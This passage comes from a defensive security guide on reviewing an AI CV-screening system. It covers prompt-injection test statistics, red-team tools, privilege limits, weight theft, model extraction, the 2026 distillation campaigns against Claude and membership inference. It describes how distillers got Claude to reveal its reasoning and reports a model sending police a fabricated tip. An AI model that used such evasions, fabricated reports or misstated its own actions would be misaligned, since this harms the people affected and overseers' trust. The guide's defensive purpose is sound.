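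The zero for web browsing has attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts it with OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Opus 4.8 without added safeguards had failed in 81 of the same 129 scenarios, so Anthropic's result is a large improvement, but it covers only Anthropic's browser products with their strongest safeguards on. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in realistic office work. None of these figures applies directly to a fine-tuned open-weight model that reads CVs, so the employer has to measure how often attacks on its own model succeed.

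### What a clean test proves

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a true success rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

Even though no attack succeeded in testing, the true success rate could therefore still be about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit. The true rate could also be far lower, or even zero.

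A 1% success rate may sound small, but an attacker rarely stops after one try. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

| Independent tests, no successes | Success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

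The employer would need about 5,840 clean tests to bring the last column down to 5%. Automated tools can run that many overnight, but making the tests independent is much harder.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology examined two automated attack tools. Once a tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reuse that trick on task after task. Both tools had checks meant to ensure variety, but these measured differences in wording, so one tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

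If the employer's 300 tests were ten techniques with 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a technique succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only ten independent results. The upper limit would be 26% instead of 1%. The test report should therefore state how many different techniques the testers tried as well as how many CVs they submitted.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's browser result, which comes from ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. But attempts within one scenario share the same task and web page, so it is safer to count scenarios. On that basis, an attacker with ten attempts could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

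Even perfectly independent tests put an upper limit on the success rate only for attacks like the ones tested. The calculation assumes that the attacker draws at random from the testers' collection, with the same chance of success each time. A real attacker studies each failure and picks whatever seems most likely to work, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. An applicant who finds a reliable wording can also sell it, and nearly every buyer would then succeed. Giving skilled testers more time might reveal these risks, but the employer would not find them by running any number of tests of the old kind.

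Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and in 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios were probably easy to break while others resisted almost everything, so extra attempts on the resistant ones achieved little. The employer should measure success after 10 and 100 attempts directly rather than calculate it from the result for one.

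### Filters, training and limits on what the system may do

A filter checks a CV before the model acts on it, or checks the model's output before it takes effect. Filters are easy to add and can help considerably. Anthropic's strongest safeguards check both incoming data and outgoing actions, and with them on, the success rate of attempted browser attacks against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. But the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's filters, and David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

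Filters can also prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. In the study reported by Help Net Security, a detection tool called PromptGuard threw out any document it flagged, along with the data the agent needed. Under one attack, the agent finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. If the employer discarded flagged CVs, it might reject a security specialist who lists prompt injection as an area of expertise. A recruiter should read flagged CVs instead.

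Training a model to resist injections avoids some of this loss, but training it on more attacks does not necessarily make it safer. The researchers retrained the same small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and, separately, on 4,282 from the other. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks already known to be vulnerable. At worst, the model trained on more attacks failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. This difference could partly be luck because there were only 40 tasks, but the model trained on more attacks also did worse in two of the three other comparisons.

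The researchers then built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the retrained agents, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The retrained model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%, so its greater resistance to attack did not come from refusing tasks.

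Developers who limit what the system may do assume that an injection will sometimes succeed. David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An applicant may not search the personnel database, so a model reading the applicant's CV shouldn't be able to either.

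The employer could apply the rule by dividing the system into parts:

1. A model with no tools reads the CV and returns a score from 0 to 100.
2. Ordinary software rejects any output that is not a number in that range.
3. A recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview.
4. A separate program sends the applicant one of several fixed emails.

An instruction hidden in a CV could still produce a false score, but it could not retrieve a salary or write to an outside address. The security engineer can confirm this by checking that the model's account has no access to the database. Ordinary software enforces the limit the same way every time, so the engineer does not need to estimate a probability from thousands of attempts.

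The evidence for such limits comes more from reasoning about design than from measured attack rates. David C points to 2025 research on building systems this way by teams including Google and ETH Zurich. Microsoft's related approach, FIDES, controls how information flows through an agent. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it is meant to block indirect prompt injection deterministically, without relying on the model's judgement. The reasoning is strong, but it holds only if the limits cover every route by which data can leave. In EchoLeak, one approved service was enough to defeat a limit of this kind, the rule on outside sites.

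Limits also remove useful features. The divided system can't write a personal reply or look up an internal candidate's record while it reads the CV. This is a small loss for the employer compared with a leak of staff records, and the employer should set limits before spending any money on filters. An agent that has to read strangers' messages and act on them all day would lose much more.

Permission settings can't protect the ranking, because the model's job is to produce a score, so the employer has to rely on weaker defences. It can convert each CV to an image and extract only the text that a person could see, which removes white-on-white instructions but not visible ones or flattering rewording. Recruiters can check the qualifications of shortlisted candidates and also read a random sample of low-ranked CVs, since every manipulated CV near the top pushes an honest one down. The test results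 then show how much manipulation still gets through, and whoever approves the release has to decide whether that amount is acceptable.

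## Protecting the model and its training data from being copied

The tests so far look for CVs that make the screening system misbehave. An attacker can also copy the model or its training data without disrupting the system, so the owner may never notice. Who is harmed and what a reviewer should check depend on what the attacker copies.

| What the attacker copies | How | Who suffers most | What a reviewer checks |
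|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Breaks into a server, or uses an insider's access | A developer that kept the weights secret | Who can read the files, and whether a large transfer raises an alarm |
| The model's abilities | Sends many queries and trains another model on the answers | A developer that sells access to the model | How much each answer reveals, and who can send how many queries |
| Facts about the training data | Studies the model's outputs or weights | The people described in the data | Whether the model reacts differently to records from its training data, or repeats them |

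Encrypting the weights and limiting queries protect against different kinds of copying, because a competitor can learn from the model's answers without having the weights, and a thief who already has the files can copy the model without querying it.

### Theft of the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights has nearly everything needed to run it. The thief pays no fees, can train away the safeguards, and has no account for the developer to close. The trade publication SecurityWeek points out that an intruder can take the weights without altering the original file, so the theft may leave no visible damage.

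Preventing copying matters most to frontier developers, which build the most capable models and sell access to weights that nobody else has. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on protecting such weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 ways to attack weights. The report estimates which attackers could carry out each attack and defines five security levels (SLs), each based on the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop.

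| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by those same hackers |

Outsiders cannot easily tell which security level the companies have reached. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers do not state their level publicly, and some model weights are still stored on researchers' own laptops.

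Work since 2024 has concentrated on the top RAND level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a voluntary standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand a state's best hackers. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes, while another organisation develops highly secure computing clusters. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach that level. EU law requires adequate protection for the most capable general-purpose models but does not name a RAND level.

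A developer's knowledge of how to build its model could also be stolen or leaked. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to training methods and design know-how, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights, which can be kept in one guarded place, because an employee can give away a useful training method in a brief conversation.

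The hypothetical employer has little reason to worry about any of this, because its base model is public and few people would pay for one company's hiring preferences. It should still use ordinary access controls for its secret adapter and log who copies it. An applicant with the adapter could practise on an exact copy of the screening system, and anyone with it could search it for traces of past applicants. A bank with a private fraud-detection model has more to lose. As SecurityWeek explains, a thief could use the stolen weights to work out how the model detects fraud and how to avoid detection.

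### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction does not require a break-in, and an attacker may need very little, as the simple screening model used earlier to explain evasion shows. That model computed a score z from three measurements of a CV and converted z into a probability p. Suppose a coaching firm knows the form of the model but not its weights, can submit any measurements it likes, and sees p. It can then recover z using the formula z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

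| Verbs, similarity, length | p | z | p rounded to one decimal | z from the rounded p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.168 | −1.6 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.599 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.802 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.069 | −2.6 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The top row gives the constant, −1.6. Subtracting it from the other values of z gives the three weights, 2, 3 and −1. The firm has copied the whole model with four queries. If the employer rounds p to one decimal place, the firm still gets about 1.8, 2.8 and −0.8, which is close enough to imitate most decisions.

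Showing only "interview" or "no interview" helps more but doesn't stop the copying. The firm can vary one measurement at a time and keep halving the range in which the answer changes. Seven halvings locate the change to within 0.01, so the firm would need about 25 queries to learn the relative sizes of the weights, which are enough to reproduce the decisions.

A large language model has billions of weights, so nobody can solve for them like this. A competitor instead copies what the model can do by collecting questions, recording the model's answers and training its own model on the pairs, a method called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes extraction when an outsider does it without the owner's permission.

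A model's answers are most useful for training a new model to imitate it when they include its reasoning, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. The new model can then imitate every step in solving a hard problem, rather than only a final answer that may be a single number. Some developers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

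In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and replace each account that gets banned.

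Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven companies and gave much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The largest counts from the two reports are:

| Company | Period | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
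|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

DeepSeek's count in February had been only about 150,000. The rise could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

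According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer by adding the same instruction to every request. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around a stronger safeguard, in which Claude returns a coded reference to its full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, so that later requests can refer back to that reasoning. The two companies saved these references and induced Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions.

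Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges for training. It says some requests contained passwords, company documents and personal details. If this is accurate, the companies' customers were victims too. The employer avoids this risk by running its model on its own servers. If it had sent CVs to a hosted service, it would have needed a contract naming every company allowed to process them.

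#### Other accusers and the replies

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. Tom's Hardware said in *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not explained its claims in detail. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

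Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, issued a joint advisory on 8 September. The advisory claimed that six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from US models. One of the six was StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

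The companies have said little in response. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter in June. Alibaba had not answered a Chinese state newspaper's request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

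China's government answered on behalf of the accused companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates a statement in which the ministry calls the accusations baseless and says distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, because US developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the US companies themselves of training on others' work without permission.

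#### What rests on the accuser alone

All of Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic can reliably count the requests it received, but identifying who sent them is harder because proxy services are designed to hide the sender. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses, payment patterns and request details to particular companies, and that other firms confirmed its findings in some cases. But it also found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When several customers share one network, Anthropic could easily attribute some exchanges to the wrong company.

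The claims about training are the hardest to check. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to improve three generations of its Qwen models, but any such training would have happened inside Alibaba, where outsiders can't observe it. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans, which is suggestive but doesn't show how much the answers improved the finished model.

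The agencies' advisory makes the accusations more credible, although Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the advisory provided no evidence. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Global Times is a state newspaper. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reports that it used its findings to argue for US export controls on chips. Several US developers have described similar traffic, so large-scale unauthorised querying probably happened, but it is not known how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

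### What a model can reveal about its training data

Even the fact that someone applied to the employer can be sensitive, because their manager at another company might learn from it that they once tried to leave.

Membership inference works because training lowers a model's loss on the examples it was trained on. A low loss on a CV is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because some CVs are predictable anyway. An attacker who obtained the employer's fine-tuned weights could account for this by comparing the CV's loss under the fine-tuned model and the public base model. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the average loss from 2.9 to 2.6 on most CVs that weren't in the training data, but from 2.9 to 2.1 on one CV. The unusually large drop suggests that this CV was in the training data. Applicants who see only an invitation or a rejection can't make this comparison.

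In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs to work out a missing detail about a person. For example, someone who knows an applicant's CV and exact score, but not the applicant's age, could submit the CV with every plausible age and see which reproduces the score. This can expose people whose records were not in the training data, because it relies on patterns the model learned from others. Vassilev and colleagues also list property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of past applicants from one college.

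The screening model might also repeat memorised text, such as an applicant's telephone number. The risk is greater when the same text appears many times in the training data, and when the employer trains the model to predict the words of each CV as well as the recruiter's decision. Predicting only the decision is enough to rank applicants, so the reviewer should ask whether the data scientist also trained the model to predict the words of the CVs.

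A reviewer can test for memorisation by planting invented applicants in the data before fine-tuning, each with a random six-digit number. After fine-tuning, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each of the million possible numbers. If the model has not memorised a planted number, that number has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking in the top 100. Several planted numbers near the top would be strong evidence of a leak.

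The easiest remedy is to remove names, addresses and telephone numbers before training, since a fair ranking doesn't depend on them. This doesn't make the data anonymous, because a list of previous jobs may identify someone just as well.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D be the past applications including one applicant's record, and D′ the same applications without it. Training has to involve some randomness, so either dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models:

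P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε (epsilon) means adding or removing one person's data barely changes which model training is likely to produce. The δ (delta) term allows for exceptions, and developers try to keep it negligible.

The limit on membership inference follows directly:

1. An attacker examines the finished model and answers "in" or "out" for one applicant. Let S be the set of models that lead to the answer "in".
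2. If the applicant's record was in the data, the chance of the answer "in" is P[M(D) ∈ S]. This is the attack's true-positive rate.
3. If the record was absent, the chance of the answer "in" is P[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate.
4. Putting these names into the definition gives: true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-positive rate + δ.

The definition covers every possible S, so the bound applies to every attack, including those not yet invented and those by someone who has stolen the weights. The table shows the bound for an attacker who mistakes one outsider in a thousand for a member of the training set, assuming δ is too small to matter.

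| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit (the formula gives 298%) |

Suppose the model was trained on 1,000 applicants' CVs. With ε at 1, this attacker could correctly identify fewer than three of those applicants on average. If the attacker also tested 1,000 people who had never applied, they would wrongly flag about one of them, so at most 73% of the flags would be correct. An applicant the attacker named could still plausibly deny having applied.

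With ε at 8, the mathematical bound would allow the attacker to find nearly all 1,000. Real attacks may find far fewer, so the model could still resist them well. But the employer would have to show that by testing, and could not promise applicants anything based on that ε alone. A statement that a vendor "uses differential privacy" is therefore of little use without the value of ε.

The reviewer should also ask what counts as one record. If the employer protects each application separately with ε at 1, someone who applied three times is protected only at ε of 3, and the highest possible true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to 2.0%. A referee whose telephone number appears in 40 CVs has almost no protection. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning, not the base model's training text or the original applications, which a thief could read directly.

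Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. They compute the gradient for each example separately, shrink any gradient above a fixed length and add random noise to the total. This takes more computation and usually makes the model less accurate, especially with a small dataset such as one employer's applications. Shrinking the gradients limits what the model learns from unusual CVs, so accuracy may fall most for applicants from small groups. An employer that adopts the method should compare the rankings for these groups before and after.

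### Limits on queries and answers

Differential privacy protects people whose records are in the training data but does little to stop a competitor from imitating the model, so developers rely on other measures to prevent imitation. Most published statistics on these measures come from campaigns that got past them, so they are better evidence of how attackers evade each measure than of how many attackers it stops.

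#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests one account can make in a given period. Such a limit can fail badly, as dividing the counts reported by Anthropic and Infobae by the number of accounts shows.

| Campaign | Accounts | Average requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

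A limit of 100 requests a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day. That is a real obstacle, but one proxy network has run more than 20,000 accounts at once. The limit would not have affected the average Moonshot account, but it would have blocked programmers and researchers who legitimately send thousands of requests.

#### Query monitoring

Model providers can monitor for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of variations on one prompt. This allowed Anthropic to detect MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But a ban may stop copying only briefly. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic also cannot tell from its counts how much copying it missed.

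Monitoring also burdens legitimate users. The developer has to keep and examine their requests, which may be confidential. Researchers who test a model's safety can be mistaken for distillers because they also send many similar prompts. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those routes most often, so honest researchers and small companies now face stricter checks.

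Developers also share signs of an attack with each other. In an April memo, the White House promised government help with this, though Lawfare found the promised measures disappointing.

#### Output restriction

Hiding part of the answer reduces what a copier can learn from each query. Anthropic reports that one laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the few successful techniques in a larger attack. A high rejection rate gives limited protection when one successful technique can be reused millions of times. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to see why a model made a mistake, and for outside researchers to check whether it reasons safely.

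#### Watermarking

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output. For example, a developer can secretly mark half of all words as preferred and make the model more likely to use them. Ordinary text would contain about 500 preferred words in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count of 600 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A model trained on watermarked answers may also come to use the preferred words slightly more often. Even if it used them only 51% of the time, their count in a sample of 100,000 words would be more than six standard deviations above that expected in ordinary text.

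At best, watermarking provides evidence of copying afterwards but does not prevent it. A copier can weaken the watermark by rewording or translating the answers before training on them. Zhipu allegedly sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up, and a similar step with another model might remove much of a watermark. Watermarking can also make the wording slightly worse for every customer. When Anthropic described in February how it identified the three companies, it mentioned network and account data but no watermark.

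#### What the employer needs

The hypothetical employer has a much smaller problem, since the most likely copier is a coaching firm that submits invented CVs. Watermarking would be pointless because the ranking model produces only a number. If the employer limits applications from each source, it should avoid blocking a family or a university careers office that shares one internet connection. The system already keeps scores from outsiders, which is the best protection. This gives applicants less information for contesting a rejection, so a recruiter should be able to explain each decision from the CV itself, without quoting the score.

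## Deciding on release and responding to attacks afterwards

By this stage the employer has a verified download, a scan that found no trigger phrase and a count of the hostile CVs that succeeded. Somebody must weigh these results against the benefits of the screening system, decide whether recruiters should start using it and answer for that decision if an attack later succeeds.

### The evidence file

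The decision-maker works from an evidence file that brings the results of the review together. For the screening system it would contain:

- the threat model, including the threats the group dropped and its reasons
- the AI bill of materials, with its list of unresolved questions
- the results of the trigger scan, with the scanner's version and settings
- the number of hostile CVs that succeeded, the number of techniques behind them and the pass mark for each test
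- a list of what nobody tested
- a hash of the complete bundle that the testers attacked

The hash matters because developers often keep changing a system while testers work on it. If the installed bundle has a different hash, the test results are for another version of the system.

Pass marks need an exact definition of success as well as a number. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, a commentary on security exercises, points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another also requires containment. The employer has the same problem if a filter flags a hostile CV but the system still ranks it near the top. The team should agree before testing that this counts as a failure.

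The plan allows 15 successful attacks, so the employer should treat 16 as a failure, even though 16 is hardly worse and any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. The employer should then either fix the system or have the person approving the release explain in writing why the mark was wrong. Otherwise the team can excuse each narrow miss, and the pass mark has no effect.

### Owning, overseeing and assuring a risk

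The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models divides responsibility for risk into four parts. The code doesn't bind the employer, but the employer can use the same division. The European Commission's October 2026 report on this commitment includes a checklist for allocating responsibility and compares the allocation with practice in other safety-critical industries.

| Responsibility | At the employer | Main task |
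|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Head of recruitment | Decides how to treat the risk, pays for the measures and signs for what remains |
| Risk support and monitoring | Security engineer and data scientist | Run the checks, watch the live system and advise the owner |
| Risk oversight | A senior executive outside recruitment | Checks that the owner manages the risk properly, and can refuse the release |
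| Risk assurance | Internal auditor or an outside firm | Examines independently whether the other three did what they claim |

The head of recruitment should own the risk because recruitment benefits from the rankings and controls how people use them. A security engineer who signed for it would be accepting a risk that somebody else could increase, for example by telling recruiters to stop checking shortlisted candidates.

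The owner also wants the system to launch, so somebody else needs the power to refuse release. A security engineer with that power may refuse too often, because an engineer takes the blame for a breach but gets no credit for faster hiring. A senior executive outside recruitment can weigh the risk of a breach against the benefit of faster hiring. If the chief executive wants to overrule a refusal, the reasons should go into the evidence file.

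The code also requires providers to supply the responsible people with staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor who can't see the test results, or an engineer with no computer to run the model on, can't carry out their responsibilities.

### What an outside audit adds

The AI Act lets the employer assess its own screening system, so an outside audit would be voluntary. One reason to commission an audit is that the employer's own staff may try only the attacks they had in mind when they built the defences. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argues that independent assessment brings a broad range of expertise and gives people more reason to believe the results are objective.

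An auditor can also find faults in the review itself. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the voluntary US practices for handling incidents with AI agents, published in October 2026, recommend that outside auditors assess an operator's controls, monitoring and incident detection. At the employer, an auditor could submit a hostile CV without warning and see whether anyone notices it.

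The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and usually sets the scope of the audit. An auditor who only reads documents could confirm that a test report exists without discovering that its 300 tests were ten techniques, each worded 30 ways. The employer should therefore ask the auditor to repeat a sample of the tests and to spend at least as long trying new attacks. It should also let the auditor report directly to the executive who oversees the risk, so that the head of recruitment can't soften the findings first.

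An audit covers one version of a system at one time, so an auditor's letter about last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

### Three options for the screening system

Suppose the testers attack the system as the developers built it, with access to the personnel database and the email server. They then write new attacks for a restricted version that has access to neither and reads only the text a person could see on the page. The results in this example are invented.

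| Test | Pass mark | As built | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake staff record leaves the system | 0 of 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| A hostile CV rises ten places | No more than 15 of 300 | 41 | 12 |
| A recruiter obtains a fake salary | 0 of 300 | 6 | 0 |

#### Release as built

The head of recruitment would like to keep both permissions for their convenience, and two leaks in 3,000 attempts may seem few. At that rate, however, 100 hostile CVs a year would have about a 6% chance of causing at least one leak:

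1 − (1 − 2/3,000)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.06

A single leak could expose many employees, and an attacker who improved with practice would do better than this calculation assumes. The system has also missed all three pass marks. The employer can remove the cause of two of these failures by giving up features it does not need, but the executive refuses to do so.

#### Refuse altogether

The case for refusing release is stronger than the restricted version's passing results suggest. The system still influences who gets a job, nobody can certify that the base model has no backdoor, and 4% of the hostile CVs rose in the ranking. If 20 of 1,000 applicants try to manipulate the ranking, a 4% success rate means that fewer than one would succeed on average. But if somebody sells all 20 a wording that works reliably, nearly all of them could succeed.

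If the executive refuses the system, recruiters might read only the first few hundred applications or turn to unapproved chatbots. The executive should still refuse if recruiters have no time to check shortlisted candidates, because the restricted version depends on those checks.

#### Release without email and database access

The employer chooses the restricted version. The fake records stayed inside because the model could no longer reach the database or the email server. The improvement in the ranking came from reading only visible text and is less certain, so the executive attaches conditions:

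1. A recruiter checks the qualifications of every shortlisted candidate before inviting anyone.
2. Each month a recruiter reads 50 randomly chosen CVs from the bottom half of the ranking. If the system had wrongly placed 5% of them there, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one.
3. A separate program sends applicants fixed emails, and the model can't alter the text.
4. The employer suspends the ranking if recruiters find three manipulated CVs on shortlists in one month.
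5. The approval ends after six months, or earlier if anyone changes the system.

The head of recruitment then signs to accept the residual risk. A useful entry would state that a manipulated CV may displace a better candidate, that 12 of 300 test attempts succeeded, that the same wording might work for many applicants, and that the base model may still contain a backdoor. An entry that said only "Residual risk: low" would be useless, because nobody could later tell what the signer had understood.

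The signature records who made the decision, but it doesn't take away any applicant's legal rights. Applicants who could lose a job through a manipulated ranking have not agreed to that risk, which is another reason for someone outside recruitment to oversee the decision.

### When to review the system again

An approval applies to one version of the system in one setting. When something changes, the employer needs to repeat only the checks whose results the change could affect.

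| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model or adapter | Origin checks, trigger scan and all tests with hostile CVs |
| Another year of applications for fine-tuning | Audit of the new records, then the scan and tests on the new adapter |
| New tool or permission | The data-flow drawing and the tests for leaks |
| New version of the text-extraction software | Tests with hidden text |
| New attack technique | An attempt to use it against the current version |
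| New use, such as ranking staff for promotion | The whole review, starting with the threat model |

New attack techniques are the easiest trigger to miss because nothing at the employer changes. One named person should read the monthly updates to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and decide whether any new technique could be used against the system.

The way people use the system can also drift without a formal change. For example, recruiters who at first read 50 candidates from each ranking might later read only the top ten. A ten-place rise would then matter much more than it did in the test. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that interaction with real users, data and tools shapes an AI system's behaviour, so an evaluation before launch can't fully predict it.

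Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* reports that Spain's AI regulator recommends tracking indicators continuously, with automatic alerts, and evaluating performance at regular intervals. The employer could track the share of shortlisted candidates whose qualifications fail a check, the number of CVs with hidden text and the distribution of scores. A sudden cluster of near-perfect scores would be worth investigating, though it might only reflect a strong group of graduates from one university.

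An expiry date on an approval helps because a busy company may never start the next review. If it doesn't, the approval ends instead of being extended. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* reports that in a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 43% of IT service management providers had run no cybersecurity assessment for a full year.

### What to log

A security team's usual logs show who logged in and which computers exchanged data. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that such monitoring may miss prompt injections and changes in a model's behaviour. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

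For each application, the employer should therefore record:

- the CV file and the exact text that the model received from it
- the hash of the bundle and the settings that affect randomness
- the score and the final ranking
- every attempt to use a tool, including those that the software blocked
- the recruiter's decision and any correction to the ranking

Blocked attempts are worth recording because they show that somebody tried to attack the system. If the restricted model tries to open the personnel database while reading a CV, the attempt fails, but the CV probably contains a planted instruction, and the security engineer should read it.

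The logs must be stored where neither the model nor its administrators can quietly change them. The database and email server should also keep their own records. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends checking an agent's account of its actions against the logs of the systems it used. His company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the advice is sound for any program that could misreport what it did.

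The same article reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that nobody detected it for 72 days. An employer that deleted its logs after 60 days could not have investigated a similar case. But the logs contain a copy of every CV, so the employer should not keep them all forever. A lawyer should set a deletion date that satisfies both the AI Act's six-month minimum and data-protection law, and decide who may keep particular records longer during an investigation.

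The employer can also leave a few of the testers' fake staff records in the database, each with a working email address used nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would suggest that somebody had copied the records.

### An attack, or an agent acting on its own

If the employer had kept the email permission and the system had sent a staff record to an outside address, investigators would need to know whether somebody had told it to.

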